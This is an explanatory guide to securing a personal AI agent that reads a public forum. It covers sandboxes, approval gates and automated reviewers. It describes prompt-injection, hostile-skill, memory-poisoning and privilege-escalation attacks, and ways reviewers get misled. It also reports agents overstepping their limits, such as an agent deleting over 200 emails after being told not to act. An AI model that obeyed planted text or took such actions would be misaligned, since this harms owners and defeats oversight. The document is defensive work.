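According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, sandbox mode determines where tools run, tool policy determines which tools the agent has, and elevated mode runs commands outside the sandbox.

Sandbox mode can be "off", "non-main" or "all". OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* gives "off" as the default, with commands running on the owner's machine without prompts. The "non-main" setting sandboxes every session except the owner's main conversation. The scheduled check that visits Moltbook runs in that conversation by default, so Ruth needs "all" to sandbox her forum visits.

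By default, the container has no network connection or administrator rights, and programs in it can't change system files. They also can't access the agent's usual workspace unless Ruth allows it. If she gives the container access to other folders, the agent can change their contents unless she marks them as read-only. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the software blocks attempts to add certain folders where programs usually keep credentials, such as the SSH key folder.

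However, the container covers only the tools. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the gateway, which manages the credentials and chat connections, among the parts that stay outside. OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" in *Sandboxing*.

A tool policy lists which tools an agent is allowed and which it is denied. A denial always overrides an allowance, and if the allowed list has any entries, the agent can use only the tools on it. Its weakness is that it restricts tools only by name. If Ruth denies the tool for writing files but leaves the command line available, the agent can still write files by running a command.

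Elevated mode lets a sandboxed agent run commands on the host, and its strongest setting also skips command approvals for the session. It affects only commands and can't restore a tool that the policy denies. An agent on a forum doesn't need elevated mode, so Ruth should disable it.

OpenClaw also provides an example configuration for a "public agent", which has its own container, no access to a workspace, and no file, command or browser tools. This is close to what a forum agent needs, but Ruth shouldn't copy it unchanged. It lets the agent start sub-agents and send messages to other sessions, but the same guide advises denying both to any agent that handles untrusted content.

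Agents on the same gateway can also message each other by default. A sandboxed agent can look up only its own session and those it started, but an unsandboxed agent can still read the sandboxed agent's sessions. Ruth's main agent could therefore open the forum agent's transcripts, including strangers' posts. She can turn this access off, or she can give the forum agent its own gateway in a virtual machine or on a spare computer. A separate gateway takes more work to set up but leaves fewer settings to get wrong.

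### NemoClaw and NanoClaw

NemoClaw, which the chip company NVIDIA released in March 2026, puts all of OpenClaw in a sandbox, not just its tools. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can write to only two folders and contact only the servers on a list. If it tries any other server, NemoClaw blocks the connection and asks the owner whether to approve it. The owner can add servers while the agent is running, but NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* explains that the owner must build a new sandbox to change the process limits.

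The default list is fairly broad. In April 2026 it included GitHub, Telegram and the npm registry of code packages, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). NVIDIA warns that data can leak through any permitted server. For example, a hostile skill might send Ruth's files to an attacker's Telegram account, and a filter that checks only the destination would let them through. An agent that only visits Moltbook needs access to just Moltbook and the agent's model provider, so Ruth should remove the other entries.

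NanoClaw, a separate program, runs each active session in its own container and destroys the container afterwards. Its developers assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed. According to NanoClaw's *Security model*, the agent can access only the folders the owner has added and can't rewrite its own configuration. A credential broker on the host keeps secrets out of the container.

For a forum agent, the most important difference between the two is probably network access. NanoClaw can restrict an agent's connections, but the setting is off by default because it breaks tools that need direct internet access. An owner who keeps the defaults gets good protection for her files and keys, but a misled agent can still send anything it sees to any server.

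Current versions of OpenClaw let the owner give each agent its own container, contrary to the claim in NanoClaw's *Don't trust AI agents* that all OpenClaw agents share one even with the sandbox on.

NanoClaw acknowledges that even in a container, "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." A misled agent can still message anyone it normally messages, delete its workspace, make purchases through services it can use, and write instructions into its own memory. If Ruth connects her mailbox to an agent in a perfect sandbox, a hostile post can still cause the agent to forward her mail.

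### What the defenses changed in tests

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on several agents, mostly with the recommended settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded on OpenClaw and 11 on NemoClaw. OpenClaw's sandbox was off, so its result shows the risk of the default settings, not the quality of the sandbox.

NemoClaw did well against attacks on the machine. Five of the 16 attacks were designed to cross a sandbox boundary, for example by collecting stored credentials. Only one of the five worked, and it extracted the agent's standing instructions. NemoClaw also stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but not from messaging people it had no reason to contact.

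NemoClaw looks much weaker in a larger study from June, *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026). Niu, Qu and colleagues ran 406 attacks each on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with extra security features, with five models. In most of the tests, they planted fake credentials in the agent's workspace and checked whether any appeared in its messages, logs or other output. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw.

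The table shows which of 11 defenses each program had. The last column gives the percentage-point change in attack success between OpenClaw and SeClaw for the attacks each defense should stop.

| Defense | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures that identify a skill's publisher | No | No | No | – |
| Sandbox for skills | No | Partial | Partial | Not reported |
| Limits on a skill's files and tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | −28 |
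| Scan of a skill's code and text | No | No | Partial | −66 |
| Memory checks and snapshots | No | No | Partial | −1 |
| Locked configuration | No | No | No | – |
| Detection of secrets in output | Partial | Partial | Partial | −12 |
| Separate contexts for separate tasks | No | No | Partial | −14 |
| Credential vault | No | No | No | – |
| Filter for incoming text | No | No | Partial | −6 |
| Check of actions against the owner's request | No | No | Partial | −9 |

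These results don't isolate the effect of each defense, because SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in other ways too. The 66-point drop is the clearest example. Some skills include a plugin, which is code that runs inside the gateway. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use, because their code never passes through the model. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins from skills. Niu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this missing feature rather than to the scan.

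But missing features account for at most 6.4 points of SeClaw's 18.6-point lead over OpenClaw, because they made only 26 of the 406 attacks impossible.

The two studies probably disagree about NemoClaw because they tested different things. Pirch and colleagues tried to get from the agent to the machine it runs on. Niu and colleagues put the credentials where the agent could already read them and let it send messages through simulated Google services. A boundary around the machine does little to protect those credentials or control those messages. The studies also describe NemoClaw's sandbox differently. Niu and colleagues describe it as little more than separate user accounts for the gateway and the tools, while Pirch and colleagues say it is a full sandbox. Neither study tested NanoClaw.

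SeClaw's benefit also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 69.7% to 21.9%. With Claude Opus 4.6, overall attack success fell only from 21.9% to 20.9%. Success fell from 54% to 18% for attacks through skills, but rose from 10% to 31.7% for attacks on memory and settings.

Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to planted instructions, from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw moved the leak elsewhere. SeClaw makes the model send notifications through a form with required fields, and a model that used to leave out a password might now enter it there. All five models are older than today's best, so the percentages are probably too high for current ones. The plugin result should still hold, since it doesn't depend on the model.

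### One agent to read, another to act

If a sandbox can't prevent misuse of what is inside it, Ruth can keep her private data and powerful tools out of the sandbox where an agent reads Moltbook. This takes two agents:

| | Forum agent | Main agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Moltbook | Ruth's mail, calendar, notes and code |
| Can do | Post on Moltbook and fill in a short report | Draft mail, arrange meetings, fix bugs |
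| Holds | The Moltbook key | Credentials for Ruth's accounts |
| Cannot reach | Her files, her other accounts, the command line | Moltbook and the forum agent's conversations |

The forum agent has no command line or browser, so to post it needs a small tool that sends requests only to Moltbook. The agent that follows Moltbook's recurring checklist then has access to little that could be stolen or misused.

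Whether this works depends mostly on what passes between the two agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the danger in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* with two agents, one that searches the web and one that controls a smart lock. The search agent couldn't open the door, but it sent the lock agent the message "Help me unlock the front door", and the lock agent unlocked it. In the main demonstration the search agent was malicious from the start, but text planted in search results could also cause a well-behaved search agent to send the message.

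Separation also fails if the powerful agent reads the hostile text. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model and uses a central model to plan the work. On the AgentDojo tests, only 0.82% of attacks succeeded. But when hostile text reached the central model in documents it had retrieved, 43% to 55% succeeded, depending on the type of harm. Ruth would recreate this problem if she let her main agent read the forum agent's transcripts.

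A summary can contain an instruction, just as a post can. If the forum agent writes "the client needs the configuration file posted today", the main agent may treat this as a task. It is safer for the forum agent to fill in a form that ordinary software checks and that has room only for a post number, a topic from a fixed list and a usefulness score from 1 to 5, not for instructions. An attacker could still persuade the forum agent to give a bad post a 5, but at worst Ruth wastes a minute reading it.

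However, the form leaves out whatever made the post useful, such as the steps for controlling a phone. Ruth can open the post herself, or have the forum agent send her a summary in a separate chat. The summary shouldn't go to her main conversation, because anything there becomes part of the main agent's context.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, applies the same separation within a single task. A privileged model sees the owner's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Suppose Ruth asks for a summary of a debugging thread:

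1. The privileged model plans the steps from her request alone: fetch the thread, have it summarized, send her the result.
2. Ordinary software fetches the thread and gives it to the quarantined model.
3. The software stores the summary under a name, such as "summary-1". It tells the privileged model the name but doesn't show it the text.
4. The privileged model tells the software to send "summary-1" to Ruth.

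A hostile post can make the summary false, but it can't add a step that reads the user's mail, because the model that chooses the steps never receives the post.

CaMeL, a 2025 system, builds on this pattern. It sets the order of tool calls based on the user's request, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check rules about that data before a tool uses it.

Ji and colleagues found a way around the fixed plan. In their example, a homeowner asks the agent to give her daughter access to the front door and says that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that gives a different ID, and the agent lets the attacker in. The agent followed the steps the owner requested, but used the wrong ID. A rule against using IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would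 also have blocked the owner's request.

A fixed plan also works poorly for a forum visit. If Ruth asks her agent to look around Moltbook and join any interesting discussion, the agent's next step depends on what strangers have written. A fixed plan works better for narrow requests, such as summarizing one thread.

### Tracking where data came from

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues proposed in January 2026, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but tracks what may have influenced them. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a separate program enforces rules that the agent can't change.

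SEAgent draws a graph of each task, with an arrow wherever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Each tool has labels that describe, among other things, whether its results are trustworthy and how sensitive its actions are. Before every tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. The main rule blocks a tool from changing or running anything of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered text from outside could have influenced the call. Another blocks the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

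| Measure | No safeguard | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct tool use, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 67.9% |

These results suggest little loss of usefulness. In a second test, which included SEAgent's memory system, overall correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. The drop was much larger for tasks with two tools, from 74.4% to 50.0%.

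However, Ji and colleagues measured protection and usefulness on different sets of tasks. A rule that bars an agent from sensitive actions after it reads outside text will stop many attacks, but it will also stop the agent from paying a bill that arrived by mail. The usefulness test seems to have contained few tasks like that, since SEAgent blocked only two legitimate ones. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labeling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let planted text through.

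Ruth would have a similar problem on Moltbook. If she labels posting as moderately sensitive, her agent can't reply to a thread it has just read. If she labels it as low-sensitivity, the main rule lets the agent post anything. She would still need to keep private data away from the agent.

SEAgent also assumes that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their task only when hostile text prompts them to. So it isn't designed to stop a hostile skill or an agent that deletes Ruth's receipts by mistake.

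### Memory that outlasts the visit

Destroying a container after each visit doesn't remove what the agent saved in its memory files, if those files are in a folder that the next container also uses. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2027), in *MEMORY Wins All*, a study released in August 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference, showed how an attacker could use this to change an agent's opinions. The attack combines a skill with ordinary-looking comments:

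1. The attacker publishes a skill that summarizes popular forum threads and saves selected comments to memory. The owner installs it.
2. The attacker posts comments that favor, say, a brand or a politician. They contain no instructions, but their choice of synonyms forms a hidden statistical mark.
3. The skill detects the mark and has the agent save those comments, with a note about which later decisions they are relevant to.
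4. The owner later asks about the brand, and the saved comments influence the answer.

Seo and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw with a local forum modeled on Moltbook. With GPT-5.5, 91.0% of answers matched the planted opinion, compared with 41.8% without the attack. For six smaller models, the attack raised the average from 17.9% to 97.9%. When two of the models drafted emails on topics where the owner had expressed no view, at least 93% of the drafts also leaned toward the attacker's opinion.

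Existing filters missed almost all of it. A model that looks for prompt injection flagged seven of the 7,000 comments, and the skill passed eight scanners and ClawHub's own checks.

But the attack depends on the skill. When Seo and colleagues removed the hidden mark and the special notes in a test with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the planted opinion appeared in only 3% to 22% of answers, depending on the topic. For three of the four topics, this was lower than with no attack. Without the mark and notes, the comments were apparently lost among the ordinary ones.

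An agent without the skill may still be unsafe. In the MissClaw experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that false claims could enter an agent's memory through ordinary saving. Opinions may be easier to plant than facts that a model already knows. When Seo and colleagues planted support for well-known conspiracy theories about history, only 28% of answers agreed with them. The figure rose to 63% when they replaced the recognizable names with invented ones.

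They also built a filter that checks each new memory for bias. It caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of legitimate ones, but it caught only 63.0% of the political entries. SeClaw's memory checks were even less effective in the June study, lowering attack success by about one point.

SEAgent instead stores the origin of each memory. If the agent later uses something it read on Moltbook, the link to Moltbook reappears in the graph, and the rules can still block a sensitive action. This wouldn't prevent a biased answer, because giving an answer doesn't require a tool call.

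Ruth can avoid most of the problem by giving the forum agent its own memory, which her main agent never loads, and deleting that memory after each visit. The forum agent would then forget the agents it has talked to. She could have ordinary software keep a list of the posts the forum agent has answered, so that it doesn't answer them again.

### A request for a file and a hostile skill

In the first test case, a post asks Ruth's agent to reply with its notes. Suppose she still has one agent but runs its tools in a container. If the container can read her workspace, the agent can open the notes and post them. Read-only access doesn't help, since it only stops the agent from changing the files.

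Hiding the workspace isn't enough either if the agent visits the forum from her main conversation. The gateway runs outside the container and loads her long-term memory and recent daily notes into that conversation, so the client's name may already be in the model's context. The agent can then post it without opening a file.

A separate forum agent solves this if its instructions and memory contain nothing private. Even if it complies fully with the request, it can reveal only its setup and its Moltbook history. The request could still reach the main agent through a written summary, and the main agent may be able to email the notes even though it can't post on Moltbook. Using the fixed form instead of a written summary keeps the request from reaching the main agent.

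The third test case is harder, because the hostile skill does something Ruth wants. Her forum agent has no command line, so it can't run the skill's script. But that doesn't protect her if she installs the skill herself for a main agent that runs without a sandbox.

In OpenClaw's default container, the script couldn't see her SSH keys or saved browser passwords, and it would have no network connection for sending out what it did find. But a skill that tidies calendar invitations needs access to her calendar. Even if she opens a connection only to the calendar service, the script can still read her appointments and might send them to a stranger in a meeting invitation.

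The container doesn't help if the skill includes a plugin, because plugins run inside the gateway. OpenClaw trusts ClawHub as a source of plugins and doesn't block dangerous code on the owner's machine by default, although owners can add their own check before installation. After ClawHavoc, ClawHub doesn't deserve that much trust. If Ruth wants a skill with a plugin, she could run it under a separate gateway on another machine, with access only to her calendar. A hostile plugin could then take or damage her calendar, but not her clients' code.

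## Approval gates, human and automated

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security describes screenshots of her chat messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

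The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", because her full inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the test. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects", which arise when the gateway summarizes a long conversation. A full inbox produces a lot of text, so the summary probably left out her instruction and the model continued without it.

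An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Software outside the model enforces the wait, so the gate doesn't depend on what the model remembers. If Yue's mail tool had held each deletion until she confirmed it, the agent could have lost her instruction and still deleted nothing.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April and found that 15 asked people to approve actions while the agent worked.

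### OpenClaw's command approvals

OpenClaw has a gate for commands that run on the owner's own machine, outside the sandbox. Ruth would have to turn it on, since by default these commands run without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes how it works with the "ask" setting:

1. The agent proposes a command. OpenClaw compares it with an allowlist, which is a list of commands this agent may run without asking. If the agent has joined several commands together, each one must match.
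2. If everything matches, the command runs.
3. If something doesn't match, OpenClaw sends a request to the owner's control panel or Mac app. She can allow the command once, allow it always or deny it.
4. If OpenClaw needs an answer and can't reach any approval screen, it refuses the command. The owner can change this default.
5. After an approval on a connected machine, OpenClaw runs the command it stored when it made the request. If the command, the folder or the session has changed since then, it rejects the run.

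The last step matters because minutes or hours can pass between the request and the answer. Suppose Ruth approves a command that runs the script tidy.py, and a hostile skill rewrites the script before it starts. The command is still the same, so OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the file's contents, and refuses to run the script if they have changed. If it can't identify exactly one file to check, it doesn't offer the approval. OpenClaw calls this protection "best-effort", since a script can load other files when it runs.

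The allowlist is easy to make too broad. An unrestricted entry for "python3" permits every Python script on the machine, including one the agent has just written. Ruth can restrict the entry to a particular script, and a stricter setting requires approval for code typed directly into a command. Another optional setting automatically allows programs that known skills refer to. She should leave that one off, because it gives a skill's author some influence over her allowlist.

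These approvals also apply only to commands. A tool that deletes mail through the mail service's own interface doesn't run a command on Ruth's laptop, so her command allowlist won't stop it. She would need a second gate in the mail tool or in the credential broker. Once she approves a command, it can change any file that her user account or sandbox settings allow.

### What people do at the gate

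An approval gate can fail even when its software works, if the person answering it says yes to everything. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers and published the results in August 2026. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

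Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Even 17% is poor, so an owner who sees only a few prompts a day may still not read them carefully.

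The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. But data from ordinary use gives the result some support. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate is partly justified, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command.

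Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

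### Rules that the owner writes

Commands are hard to read, so people might do better with prompts in plain language, or with rules they set in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested both with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

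One group approved every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach blocked |
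|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-first design, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

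Most of the failure came from "ask". Participants chose it for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules sent them 199 overreach actions to review, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran because of an "allow" rule. None of the necessary actions involved private information, so a "never" rule for private information would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know in advance what the agent would need to do that day, and neither does an owner setting up a new agent.

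It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Their prompts left out the actions they had already forbidden, so the remaining ones may have seemed more acceptable. That can't be the whole explanation, because even when the forbidden actions are counted, about 60% of overreach went ahead with rules and 40% without. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the danger. People in all three groups reported a similar sense of control, so an owner can't judge whether a gate works by how much in control she feels.

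In the second group, the model's automated review caught all seven overreach actions and referred them to the participants, who then approved nearly half.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. Some participants may have liked the extra actions. The study counts calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but 88% of participants who reviewed each action individually allowed it. Posting about the trip is harder to defend, but 48% of participants whose rules required their approval for it allowed it, compared with 21% in the group without rules.

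Ruth should therefore use "never" wherever she can. A forum agent has no reason to delete mail or read bank transactions, and if a rule forbids these actions, she can't approve them by mistake. She will still need "ask" for some of her main agent's work.

### Prompts that describe the consequence

Better information can improve reviewers' decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In its example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent fill report.csv with the individual invoice entries. The agent later requests permission to email that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the reviewer no reason to object.

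Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
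| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, a reviewer shown the fourth kind of prompt reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt doesn't label this a violation, and the reviewer can check the statement by opening the events it is based on.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of organizing them is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, both prompts did equally badly, and people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each.

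The volunteers also had reason to be alert because half of what they saw was malicious. Ruth might go weeks without a bad request, and the testers in Anthropic's study saw only one in a whole session. At 33 seconds a decision, 60 prompts a day would also take her more than half an hour. These prompts are practical only if she sees few of them.

Hossain and colleagues then let the software behind the prompt decide without asking the user. It records which files the agent made from which others, checks the result of each action against the user's restriction, and blocks any action that violates the restriction or that it can't judge. In tests with two small models, the number of attacks that caused an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

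When records were incomplete, blocking every unclear case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and asking a person about the unclear ones, telling them what evidence is missing. This would keep prompts few and use the person's knowledge where the software lacks it.

### How automated review works

An automated reviewer is a second model that decides whether the agent's next action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains one design in detail:

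1. Some actions skip the review because they can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For the rest, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
3. A quick check gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking.
4. If the quick check blocks the action, the reviewer looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
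5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in the user. If there is no way to ask her, the program stops.

The reviewer does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to argue for approval. The reviewer also does not see tool results, which may contain text planted by a stranger, although the agent has still read them. A separate program scans tool results for planted text and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

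The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of Anthropic employees' work. Adding the second step reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. People turn off a reviewer that interrupts them too often, so it is probably worth accepting some of these additional dangerous actions.

OpenAI's Auto-review works in a similar way for its coding agent Codex, but it only reviews actions that fall outside the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, three of which ended with a question to the user. OpenAI describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

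### What automated reviewers miss

The measured miss rates depend heavily on the kind of danger and on how the testers chose their cases:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| OpenAI, April | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
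| OpenAI, April | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to ordinary owners because agents had actually attempted those actions, but it is also the least precise. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had noticed it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

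The 0.7% miss rate covers only attacks that run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues report a rate of 9.8% when they also count destructive deletions and tampering, but they consider most of the additional cases too minor to block.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorize such a drastic step. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

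The British AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode from outside. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that included inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agent work. Apollo shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo next tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks in this set that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

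The change shows how much a reviewer depends on context. Sending a file to a repository can be routine work or a leak, and the command may look the same in both cases. Ruth's reviewer would also need to know that anyone can read Moltbook and that her notes are confidential.

These miss rates apply only once the agent has attempted something dangerous, so they don't measure an owner's chance of suffering harm. They also don't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and say it offers no guarantee of security. Willison (2026) discusses an attack that got past auto mode in most runs, and advises putting any unattended coding agent in a sandbox.

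### When to keep a person involved

The experiments give little support for asking people about everything, but they don't show that human review is useless. Wang and colleagues argue that human participation can't be removed, mainly because only the owner knows some of the information a reviewer needs. Ruth knows she needs a certain folder for her taxes, but if she has never mentioned this, even a perfect model can't learn it from her request. Wang and colleagues add that a model acting as reviewer can be manipulated in the same ways as the agent, and that a rule written by the owner is more reliable than a model's guess at what she wants.

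They also cite industry practice, since none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model alone to infer the user's intent. That argument has weakened since Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August and, in late October, began extending it to most Claude apps on those plans. Companies evidently no longer see human approval as a necessary default.

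The argument about missing information is stronger, but it depends on the owner applying what she knows when the prompt appears. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had missed, so an ordinary prompt after the automated review would have helped very little. However, the testers were judging a stranger's project and had no private knowledge to contribute.

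Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For a personal agent, the equivalent is an action that is rare, hard to reverse and dependent on the owner's private knowledge, such as permanently deleting mail or sending a client's code to someone new, but not reading a calendar. A person should review these few actions, with the consequence spelled out, when she has half a minute to consider them.

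A fixed rule should block some actions before they reach any reviewer. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule in Claude Code blocks an action in every mode, even when the user has turned off permission checks. If Ruth never wants her agent to touch the receipts folder, a fixed rule is better than having a model or a tired person decide each time.

### Forum visits while the owner sleeps

Nearly all the miss rates come from coding agents, and a forum visit differs from coding in ways that mostly make review harder.

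Nobody may be there to answer an agent's approval requests. An agent that visits Moltbook every 30 minutes makes 16 visits in an eight-hour night. If each visit produces one request, Ruth wakes up to 16 prompts about threads that have moved on, and she will probably clear them without reading much. It is safer to refuse any request she doesn't answer. A refusal is also less disruptive on a forum than in coding. Nobody is harmed if an agent's comment about a podcast skill never appears, but one refused coding request can hold up a whole night's work.

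The reviewer may also have no reliable statement of what the owner wanted. Anthropic's reviewer uses the user's messages to decide what she has authorized, but a scheduled visit starts without a new request from her. If the gateway presents Moltbook's checklist to the reviewer as though Ruth had written it, the forum's operators can authorize actions in her name.

Anthropic had a similar problem with sub-agents. The main agent's instruction replaced the user's message, so whatever the sub-agent did seemed authorized. Anthropic began also reviewing the instruction when the main agent delegated the task, while it could still be compared with the user's actual request. For a forum visit, Ruth could write a short standing policy, and the gateway could give it to the reviewer and label the checklist as outside text.

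Harm is also harder to recognize on a forum than in coding. A dangerous coding command often looks dangerous, because it deletes a database or uploads a file of passwords. On a forum, a harmless comment and a leak are both text sent to the same address. A reviewer that never receives tool results can read the comment, but can't tell whether a name in it came from another post or from Ruth's private notes. Withholding tool results protects the reviewer from hostile posts, but also removes the evidence it needs to spot this kind of leak.

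OpenClaw has its own automated reviewer. In its "auto" setting, commands that match the allowlist run directly, and the rest go to the reviewer and then, if necessary, to the owner. The miss rates for Claude Code and Codex aren't enough for Ruth to judge how well this reviewer works, especially on forum posts, which neither company set out to test.

The human results may carry over better. Yan's participants handled everyday tasks in plain language and still approved many actions outside the user's request. An owner checking a prompt on her phone between meetings has no obvious advantage over them.

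### A request for a file and the deleted receipts

In the first test case, a post asks Ruth's agent to reply with its notes. Suppose the agent posts by running curl, a program for sending web requests, and Ruth has put curl on her allowlist so the agent can post at night. The reply then goes out without an approval prompt. She can restrict the entry to Moltbook's address, which stops the agent from using curl to send the notes to another site, but the agent can still put them in a Moltbook comment.

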